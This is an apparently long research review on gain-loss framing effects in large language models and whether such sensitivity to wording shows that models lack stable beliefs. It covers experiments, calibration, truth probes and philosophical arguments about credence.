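# Framing sensitivity as evidence about whether language models hold stable beliefs

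## What framing effects, credences and probes are

A framing effect is a change in an answer or a choice that comes from describing the same facts in different words. Psychologists have documented such effects in people for more than forty years, and large language models show them too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found a framing effect in every model tested. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what the effect reveals in a model, and in particular whether a model can have stable beliefs about the facts if its answers change with the wording.

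The standard example is a disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. A group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the sure option and 28 percent chose the gamble. Another 155 students read a version that described the outcomes as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the sure option and 78 percent chose the gamble.

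Saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so neither option is better in expected lives saved. Neither preference is wrong, and Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, describes risk aversion as a taste, not an error. But the preference should not depend on whether the options are described with "saved" or "die", a requirement decision theorists call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and losses.

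The experiment recorded choices, not beliefs. The problem stated the probabilities, so the students did not have to judge how likely anything was. Each student saw only one version, so the 50-point shift is a difference between two groups, and no individual student gave contradictory answers. With a language model, a researcher can put both versions to the same system repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation.

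Framing affects people's choices, but less than the first experiment suggested. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports pooled results in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments of many designs, with about 30,000 participants, found d = 0.31. A 2018 update, which corrected for journals' tendency to publish mainly positive results, found 0.52. For problems built like the disease problem, d is about 0.60. In more than 40 studies of that type, 63 percent of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41 percent under loss wording. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) also reports 0.60 for the disease problem, across 36 samples with 6,271 people, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment.

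The framing effect does not appear in every study. Gaines tested a version about COVID restrictions on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most other replications during the pandemic did find the effect, and *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reported an effect size of d = 0.69. Kühberger also describes an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths.

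Not all gain and loss wording works on the same thing. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted the experiments by what the wording affects:

- Risky-choice framing affects how willing people are to take a risk. The disease problem belongs here.
- Attribute framing affects how people evaluate a feature of an object or event. Beef that is 80 percent lean is also 20 percent fat.
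- Goal framing affects how well a message persuades. A leaflet can tell patients what they gain by attending a screening or what they may lose by staying away.

Kühberger describes the evidence as strong for risky-choice framing and as more limited but mostly positive for attribute framing. Meta-analyses of goal framing report very small effects, most of them not significant. Attribute framing is the closest of the three to a question about belief, because the reworded feature can itself be a probability. For example, a project with a 70 percent chance of success can also be described as having a 30 percent chance of failure.

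### Credence, stability and calibration

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences attach to propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. On this definition, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possibilities, even if their wording differs. For example, if 600 people are at risk and "200" means exactly 200, then "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" express the same proposition, so a single credence applies to both.

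A credence is stable if it stays the same when the proposition is reworded and the evidence is unchanged. It can still change in response to new evidence.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, build this requirement into their notation. They write c([x],[y]) for a model's credence that y is the correct answer to question x. Square brackets mean "this string and every other string with the same meaning", so paraphrases receive the same credence by definition. Matta and colleagues use it as a reference for measurement, without assuming that any real model has such a credence. If x and x′ are two wordings of one question, the size of the failure is |c(x,y) − c(x′,y)|, the difference between the confidence estimates a researcher obtains for them. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, count an estimate as robust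 if switching between any two equivalent prompts changes it by no more than a small amount ε.

Some gain-loss pairs involve a claim and its negation, such as "the operation will succeed" and "the operation will fail". The two probabilities should add up to one, a requirement called complement consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses bets to show why violating this requirement is a defect. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay for bets in proportion to credence. This person pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

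Stability is a different matter from accuracy. A credence is accurate to the extent that it lies close to the truth value of the proposition, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared distance over many cases:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the credence in case i and oᵢ is 1 or 0. A model that gives 0.95 to a false claim under every wording is perfectly stable and badly wrong.

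Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true, and under one wording a model gives each claim a confidence of 0.7. Under another wording, it gives 0.9 to fifty claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.5 to the other fifty, of which 25 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, but its confidence in every claim differs by 0.2 between them.

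A procedure can be well calibrated even if it ignores the question. Matta and colleagues point out that a program that always outputs a model's overall rate of correct answers is perfectly calibrated. Xia and colleagues simulated such a case, with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. An estimator that always returned 0.5 had a calibration error of 0.00 but was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was also entirely stable, which shows that stability, though necessary for the kind of credence at issue, is not sufficient.

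### From a prompt to an answer

Researchers can observe a language model's computation, but they cannot look up a credence in the model as they would an entry in a table. The computation runs roughly as follows.

1. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list for every token, drawing on the tokens that came before it. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the main stream of each, or about 131,000 numbers for a single token.
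3. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the final token into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The setting T, called temperature, controls how far the probabilities spread out. A low temperature puts nearly all of the probability on the top-scoring token.
4. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

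The two versions of the disease problem contain different tokens, such as "saved" and "die", so their activations differ from the start in any model, whatever it believes. A difference in activations alone is therefore not evidence that a belief has changed.

A language model's last step is to draw tokens at random, so the same prompt may produce the sure option on one run and the gamble on the next. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore ran each version of their scenarios 30 times under each condition, at a temperature of 1.0. If we treat the resulting frequency as a credence, an answer that appears in 70 percent of runs has a credence of 0.7. Matta and colleagues call this an assumption, and a usually tacit one. The randomness comes from drawing tokens, not from uncertainty about the world, and need not match that uncertainty.

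A researcher can also ask the model how likely a claim is. The model samples the number it gives, called its stated probability, like any other text. Treating that number as the model's credence assumes that the model has accurate access to its own state and can express it as a number.

### How a probe works

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of its written answers. To do this, they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the activations, without changing the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the standard method, which its simplest case illustrates.

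They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, each with a label of 1 or 0. They fed every statement to the model and recorded the activations at the final token, because by that point the model has had the whole sentence to work with. They did this separately at each layer. They then set aside 30 percent of the statements for testing and trained a probe on the rest. For a linear probe the formula is

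p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, minus the average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements tend to come out near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction because true and false statements separate along it.

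Researchers test the probe on statements that were not in its training data. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true statement receives a higher value than a randomly picked false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

A high score on the type of statement a probe was trained on is weak evidence that it detects truth, because it may detect something that merely accompanies truth in the training set. Researchers therefore also test probes on other types of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on the plain city statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. They were detecting a feature that goes with truth only in sentences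 without "not". This failure disappeared in the middle layers. A probe's output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a statement is to be labelled "true". It resembles a credence, but further evidence is needed to show that the model has a corresponding degree of belief and uses it.

### The question and four answers to it

A model may answer differently depending on whether a prompt describes gains or losses. What this shows about whether the model has a stable credence depends on the assumptions behind the test. Matta and colleagues observe that failing a coherence test is evidence that either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the measurement doesn't reflect them faithfully, or both. When the measurement is a choice, we must also assume that the change in wording didn't affect anything besides belief that influences the choice.

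One view is that the model has no stable degree of belief behind its answers. Another is that it has a stable credence, but a distortion arises somewhere between that credence and the answer. A third is that the wording changes how the model values the outcomes, or what information the message conveys, without changing its credence. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) takes a related position on people, treating their framing effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. The last view is that a belief belongs to a model together with the particular text in its context window, or that having a belief is a matter of degree.

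## How much gain and loss wording changes what models choose

In an early test, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave classic vignettes from psychology to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and found a framing effect. Later work uses newer models and many more scenarios. Most of the evidence on choices comes from three 2026 studies, which differ in what they reword, and one of them also changes the payoffs.

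### A sure option against a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand built four scenarios modelled on the disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, an organisation may lose a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option is certain to keep a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps all of it or none. The original set used gain wording for the outbreak and the fund and loss wording for the storm and the wildfire, so a difference between the two pairs could have come from the topics rather than the wording. To address this, the researchers added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording. For example, the safe option in the original outbreak scenario is described as 200 people being saved, and in the mirrored version as 400 people dying.

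Six models made 11,519 choices, some after reading information cards about the two options. The table gives the wording gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model took the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording. Each gap is based on about 120 runs per wording, weights every topic equally and is calculated from unrounded percentages.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss (%) | Gap with no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
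|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 38 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 59 | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 / 28 | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 70 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 / 5 | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 / 23 | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, all six models gambled more under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. The smallest gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, was 27 points (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 36), so chance variation between runs does not explain the effect.

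The gaps are also larger than the 22-point average that Kühberger reports for people on problems of this type, but the percentages measure different things. In a human experiment, 41 percent is the share of people who chose the sure option, while for a model it is the share of runs in which the same system chose it. When the chance of success is exactly 1 in 3, the two options also keep the same amount on average, so a slight change in which one the model favors can switch its answer in most runs and produce a large gap.

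The outbreak and storm scenarios give the gamble's chance of success as 1 in 3, but the fund and wildfire scenarios give only a range of 10 to 50 percent, so choices in those two can also depend on the model's own estimate. An agent that cares only about the expected amount should gamble if it thinks the chance of success is above 1/3. Loss wording could increase gambling by making losses weigh more heavily or by raising the model's estimate within the range, and the choices alone don't show which happened.

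### What the information cards changed

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether a decision maker who reads more relies less on the wording. In three quarters of the runs, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. Each card had a line on each option, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects or who would be affected. The gap between gain and loss wording was smaller in every model with a limit of two cards than with no cards. As the limit rose, the gap kept shrinking in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in Qwen3 it grew back to 10 points.

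GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points with no cards, 36 with two and 66 with four. Four cards made the model more cautious under both wordings, raising its safe choices from 83 to 100 percent under gain wording and from 23 to 34 percent under loss wording. The rise was larger under gain wording, so the gap was no smaller with four cards than with none.

Information may not fully explain the smaller gaps in the other models. The prompt format also changed, because models answered immediately when there were no cards but otherwise first named the cards they wanted and then answered in a second turn. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem. From two cards to four, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

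Most details on the cards also count against the gamble, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the outbreak, for instance, the gamble takes effect two weeks late and has unknown side effects. When allowed three or four cards, the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90 percent of runs. A model that leans towards the gamble under loss wording is then given mostly reasons to avoid it, so the gap between its choices under the two wordings can shrink even if it is as sensitive to the wording as before. The cards also give outcomes as both amounts kept and amounts lost. In Druckman's experiment with people, mentioning survivors and deaths together was enough to remove the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand note that separating these explanations would require cards balanced between the options.

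The size of the gap depends heavily on the exact sentences. The researchers also ran two paraphrases of each original scenario, with the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. With no cards, the gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one prompt, the outbreak in which 400 people will die. Without the outbreak topic, their gaps were 3 points or less. The outbreak prompt is closest to the textbook disease problem and explicitly mentions deaths, and the models may be responding to either the familiar text or the mention of deaths.

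*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much familiarity with the experiment can matter. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the disease problem as a routine task. It took the sure option almost every time, with a gap of only 2 points between the two wordings. When the prompt said which psychological effect was under study, the gap rose to 62 points, and to 79 points on an invented scenario about a logistics failure. The larger effect on new material counts against the model simply recalling the published percentages. Bose points out that it may still have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out and acted accordingly. His evidence comes from one model and one pair of scenarios.

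The result is relevant to Chandramouli and Gernand's gaps because their prompt told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study. The prompt did not mention framing, and Bose did not test whether such a hint is enough.

### Advice about a risky step

A model that gives advice usually judges one proposed action. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios of this kind, 60 each on healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. Every scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Seven models answered "yes",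 "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

The recommendation changed category between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4 percent), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63 percent). The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two changes make up 92 percent of the total, and in both, loss wording made the advice more cautious.

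In Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, loss wording had the opposite effect and made models take more risks. This is probably because loss wording in the outbreak scenario applies to both options and turns the sure option into a certain loss, whereas in the startup question it applies only to the proposed investment, which is now described as having a chance of failure. The outbreak scenario is what Levin and colleagues call risky-choice framing, and the startup question is close to what they call attribute framing, as when beef is described by its fat content. Loss wording therefore has no single effect on how much risk models take.

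Reversals were rare, as we would expect if the advice depended on how strongly a model leaned for or against the action, with one cut-off for "yes" and a lower one for "no". A moderate shift caused by the wording would then move many answers across one cut-off but very few across both. The risk ratings are consistent with this, since they averaged only 0.285 points higher under loss wording. The ratings don't show what the leaning consists of, which could be a credence, a weighing of the outcomes or a mixture.

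Loss wording raised rated risk most when success was unlikely, by 0.535 points at a 20 percent chance of success compared with 0.109 at 80 percent. At 20 percent, the loss version contains the figure 80 percent next to the word "not", while the gain version contains only the figure 20 percent. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of describing failure instead of success from the effect of printing a larger number.

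Models sample their answers, so some disagreement would appear even if the wording had no influence. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 32 of the scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They rewrote the prompts in a more conversational style and ran each one three times. Gain-worded and loss-worded runs disagreed in 34.3 percent of comparisons, about 27 percentage points more than the 7.1 percent for two runs of the same prompt. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in sampling, so the 7.1 percent is likely lower than what users see at ordinary settings.

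### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the effect, using the same three models and 32 scenarios. Their more successful method rewrites the prompt before the model sees it. If the prompt gives only a 60 percent chance of success, or only a 40 percent chance of failure, the rewritten version states both figures. Category changes fell from 34.2 percent to 6.7 percent, and the difference in rated risk nearly disappeared.

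The large drop is not very surprising, because the gain and loss versions become the same sentence. The rest of the prompt was already identical, so the model receives the same text twice. The remaining 6.7 percent is disagreement between repeated runs, which is why it is close to the 7.1 percent measured earlier. Rewording the prompts this way is a sound practical remedy, since two users who phrase the same probability differently will get the same advice apart from sampling noise. It does not make the model less sensitive to wording, and it does not show whether the advice is good.

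The other method is more informative about the model itself. It kept the gain and loss sentences and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them, whatever the phrasing. Category changes fell only to 22.8 percent. Subtracting 40 from 100 is trivial for these models, so arithmetic errors probably don't explain the remaining changes. The models may not have relied on the result despite the instruction, or the wording may affect the advice through something other than the probability.

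### Reasoning models and conversational models

Much of the optimism about newer models comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models on choices between two gambles. Six were intermediate training stages of one open model family, Olmo 3. Each model answered each of the 324 questions ten times. The questions differed in the order of the options, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw the odds or a list of past payoffs.

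The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems, behaved much like an agent that always picks the higher expected payoff. Among the leading commercial systems, these were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5, and the order of the options often changed their answers. A comparison of open models suggests that training causes the difference, since the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models and its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models.

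Ge and colleagues also report that gain or loss framing strongly affected the conversational models and hardly affected the reasoning models. Their appendix shows that they use "framing" in an unusual sense. It lists one gamble as a choice between 5,000 with probability 0.8 and 3,500 for certain, with the word "Lose" in brackets before each amount. Adding the word turns winning money into losing it, so the two versions describe different outcomes. To change only the wording, one could give the person 5,000 first and then describe the sure option as either keeping 3,500 or losing 1,500.

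Their measure of consistency confirms this reading:

frame consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option, and the sum runs over the set X of question contexts. In the gain version of the gamble above, the risky option wins 4,000 on average, so an agent that maximises expected payoff always picks it and p(gain) is 1. In the loss version, the risky option loses 4,000 on average and the sure option loses 3,500, so the same agent never picks the risky option and p(loss) is 0. The difference inside the bars is then 0, and the agent gets the maximum score of 1. An agent that picks the risky option in both versions scores 0.

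This is a sensible standard for payoffs that change sign. It would be backwards for the disease problem, because description invariance requires the same choice under both wordings. An agent that always chooses by coin toss would also get a perfect score on this measure, since p would be 0.5 in both versions. According to the fitted model, the 360 people in the study chose between losses almost at random, which may help explain why they scored as less affected by framing than the conversational models.

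The experiment shows that reasoning models can correctly compare expected payoffs for both gains and losses, but not that they ignore a change of description. Chandramouli and Gernand, who tested no reasoning models, cite it as evidence that such models are largely insensitive to gain-loss framing, but the appendix does not support that broader claim. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4 percent of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, where only the wording differed.

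### Whether a calculable answer makes the difference

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, it was one of the models that calculated and chose consistently, but in Zhang and colleagues' main test its advice changed category in 32.6 percent of comparisons. Its self-rated confidence also moved by an average of 1.57 points between wordings, more than twice as much as any other model's.

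One explanation is that a model can calculate which gamble is better. An expected gain of 4,000 is more than 3,500 however the choice is worded. The startup question can't be calculated this way because the prompt omits how much a positive outcome would bring and how badly the person needs the savings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios lack this kind of information. Wording can influence a choice more when calculation doesn't settle it. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, similarly suggests that framing effects in models may reflect human decision habits embedded in language rather than a quirk of computation.

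The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of change was only 14.1 percent with the conversational prompts, which kept the same facts and numbers, so the calculation was no easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8 percent in the main test to 32.0 percent with these prompts. The smaller set of scenarios may explain some of these differences, but they suggest that Gemini's rate of "about a third" applies to one template rather than to the model in general.

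The studies also differed in the answers they allowed. Ge and colleagues required a choice between A and B, while Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain", and 98 percent of the category changes in their study involved that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely switched its advice between "yes" and "no" (0.21 percent), so it might have looked nearly as stable as it did with the gambles if those had been the only options.

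None of these studies tests this directly, which would mean giving one reasoning model properly reworded problems, some with a clear best option and some without, and keeping everything else the same. The nearest evidence is mixed. In Bose's routine version of the disease problem, the options have equal expected value, and gpt-oss-120B still chose the same way under both wordings. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found large shifts in a voting problem that also has no calculable answer. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. One version opens with the individual's guaranteed survival, and the other describes what happens to the group. The share choosing B rose from 0 to 67 percent in Gemini models and from 11 to 100 percent in Llama models.

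That problem does not strictly test gain-loss framing, and each model answered each version only five times. The sensible choice also depends on a belief about how likely others are to choose B, which the prompt does not supply. The wording may have changed the models' estimate of that likelihood.

A model's choices can also stay stable when wording has a considerable effect on the probabilities behind them. The models discussed so far date from early 2026 or before. In autumn 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, they gave it a standard framing problem 500 times in each wording. Jev chose the sure option in 100 percent of the gain-worded runs and 97 percent of the loss-worded ones, but the probability it assigned to the gamble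 was 34 points higher under loss wording. Its choice rarely changed because that probability usually stayed below one half, and Jev reports whichever option has the higher probability.

In an edited scenario, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs, and this time loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. These probabilities measure how strongly Jev favours one option over the other, not its credences about the outbreak. But they show that the change in choices is a poor guide to the size of the shift in preference. A small shift can reverse most choices when the options are nearly tied, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, while a shift of 34 points can leave nearly all choices unchanged when one option is far ahead.

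## The view that no stable belief lies behind the answers

If a model gives different answers to the gain and loss versions of one question, it is natural to ask which answer reflects what it really believes. The most sceptical view is that neither does, because the model has no stable belief for them to reflect. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives a closely related argument, based on inconsistent bets and preferences rather than on wording. A version for framing runs as follows:

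1. We attribute beliefs to a system in order to explain and predict what it does.
2. Beliefs can explain behaviour only if the behaviour is at least roughly coherent, because the same belief has to account for many different choices.
3. To recover a credence from choices, decision theory requires that the choices stay the same when only the description of the options changes.
4. Language models' choices change with the description.
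5. So no single credence fits a model's choices. Since a credence is nothing over and above what explains the choices, the model has no determinate credence.

The experiments on choices support the fourth premise. The third is less familiar and carries most of the weight.

### Why recovering a credence requires invariance

Decision theorists use representation theorems to infer an agent's credences from its choices. These theorems prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some set of credences and utilities, where utilities measure how much it values each outcome. The best known is Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954. Wilder suggests in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can call the probabilities it yields the agent's beliefs.

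For example, one ticket might pay $100 if an operation succeeds, and another $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. Because the prizes are equal, an agent who wants the money should take whichever ticket it thinks is more likely to pay. We vary the number of red balls until the agent is indifferent between the tickets. If that happens at 70 red balls, the agent's credence that the operation will succeed is 0.7.

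Now suppose the urn has 60 red balls and we offer the choice twice. When the first ticket pays "if the operation succeeds", the agent prefers it to the urn, so its credence must be above 0.6. But the agent prefers the urn when the same ticket pays "unless the operation fails", so its credence must also be below 0.6, which is impossible. If we had used only one wording, we would have obtained a credence, but we could not have used it to predict the agent's choices under the other wording.

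Savage's set-up already assumes invariance, so his theorem does not list it as an axiom. Savage defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The two descriptions of the ticket assign the same outcomes to the same states, so they describe the same act, and the theory cannot represent an agent who likes an act better under one description than under another.

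We could make the choices formally consistent by treating the two wordings as two acts and using a separate credence for each. But as Wilder points out, any behaviour can look rational if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. A credence that applied to only one sentence also wouldn't help us predict how the agent responds to the next.

The argument is weakest where it infers from broken invariance that there is no credence. A representation theorem yields credences and utilities together. If choices vary with the wording, no single pair of credences and utilities fits them all, but the credences may have stayed fixed while the utilities changed. The ticket example rules this out because the prize is always $100. The disease problem does not, since "400 people will die" may make the same outcome seem worse. Most of the evidence on models' choices comes from problems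 like the disease problem or from requests for advice, so it supports the fourth premise better than the conclusion.

### Whether the architecture makes models incoherent

Goldstein argues that some incoherence follows from the way language models produce text, so that no amount of further training would remove it. He imagines asking a model, in separate conversations, to choose between two of three actions, and supposes that its answers follow these probabilities:

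| Ranking of the actions | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then C, then A | 0.2 |
| C, then A, then B | 0.2 |
| C, then B, then A | 0.2 |

A ranks above B with a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and B ranks above C with the same probability. But C ranks above A in the last three rows, whose probabilities also add up to 0.6. A model that always gives its most likely answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If it would pay a little for each swap, a trader could have it swap A for C, C for B and B for A, leaving it with A again and less money. No set of credences and utilities can represent these cyclic preferences.

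A committee's majority votes can cycle in the same way, even when every member has a consistent ranking. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one ranking, its most likely answers do not cycle. Goldstein accepts that the extent of the problem depends on how uncertain models are and on whether the competing rankings largely agree. The argument therefore describes one way models can be incoherent, but experiments have to establish how often this happens.

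Framing effects are in one respect less damaging than circular preferences. Goldstein notes that even prospect theory, which can explain the disease problem, does not allow circular preferences.

### Answers constructed on the spot

Psychologists have reached a similar view of people. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when they set a price and on the odds when they choose. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recall one they already had, and that the method of asking affects the result.

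Nick Chater's book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) extends this idea to beliefs and motives. Chater argues that people have no hidden store of settled attitudes. In his account, the brain improvises an answer, guided by memories of earlier improvisations, and people mistake the result for a report of a belief or motive they already had.

Language models almost literally construct their answers on the spot, since they compute their activations afresh for every prompt. But a constructed answer can still be stable. A pocket calculator holds no stored answer to 7 × 8, yet it produces 56 every time. A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, also stay the same from one prompt to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that standing representations would lie in the weights and momentary ones in the activations. The construction of answers is therefore evidence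 against stable belief only if it gives different results for the same question.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose that a chatbot plays a character that suits the conversation so far, and that the underlying model can produce many such characters. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally settled on one. A chatbot can answer the questions without having settled on one, in which case there is no fact about which object it has in mind. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

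The account suggests that a model may play a more cautious adviser when a question is worded in terms of losses than when it is worded in terms of gains. Each answer would then show what that adviser would say, not what the model believes. The account leaves open whether a character has its own beliefs during a conversation. The view that belief belongs to a context is based on the possibility that it does.

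### How much incoherence interpretationism tolerates

The sceptical argument assumes interpretationism, the view that a credence is whatever best explains behaviour. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summarise the view as holding that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder quote this summary in full in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). It includes no condition on what goes on inside the system.

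Being able to predict a system's behaviour is too weak a test of whether it has beliefs, since we can predict a thermometer perfectly. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Attributing beliefs to a thermometer adds nothing to those explanations.

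The strictest reading of "sufficiently well" requires behaviour to satisfy every axiom of decision theory, so one reversal between wordings is enough to disqualify a system. Goldstein rejects this as too strong, since human preferences may violate the axioms too. A more common position is that an agent's credences and utilities are the most natural ones that approximately match its choices, which allows for local failures. Goldstein says interpretationists can accept an agent that maximises expected utility 95 percent of the time and chooses at random otherwise, or one that maximises it except where a specific bias interferes.

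A framing effect can be a bias of the second kind if it is regular. If loss wording always makes a model slightly more cautious, an observer who knows this can still predict its answers from one credence plus a correction for the wording. Zhang and colleagues' results largely fit this pattern, since nearly all the changes in advice were single steps towards caution. Chandramouli and Gernand's results fit it less well, because paraphrasing alone changed the size of the gap considerably in some models. For an interpretationist, regularity matters more than size, because a 30-point shift that always occurs is easier to correct for than a 10-point shift whose direction depends on the sentence.

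Goldstein still doubts that models qualify as having beliefs and desires. When people depart from rational choice, psychologists explain it as a bias acting on underlying beliefs and desires. He argues that we already have a better explanation for a model's departures, which is that its output followed its token probabilities.

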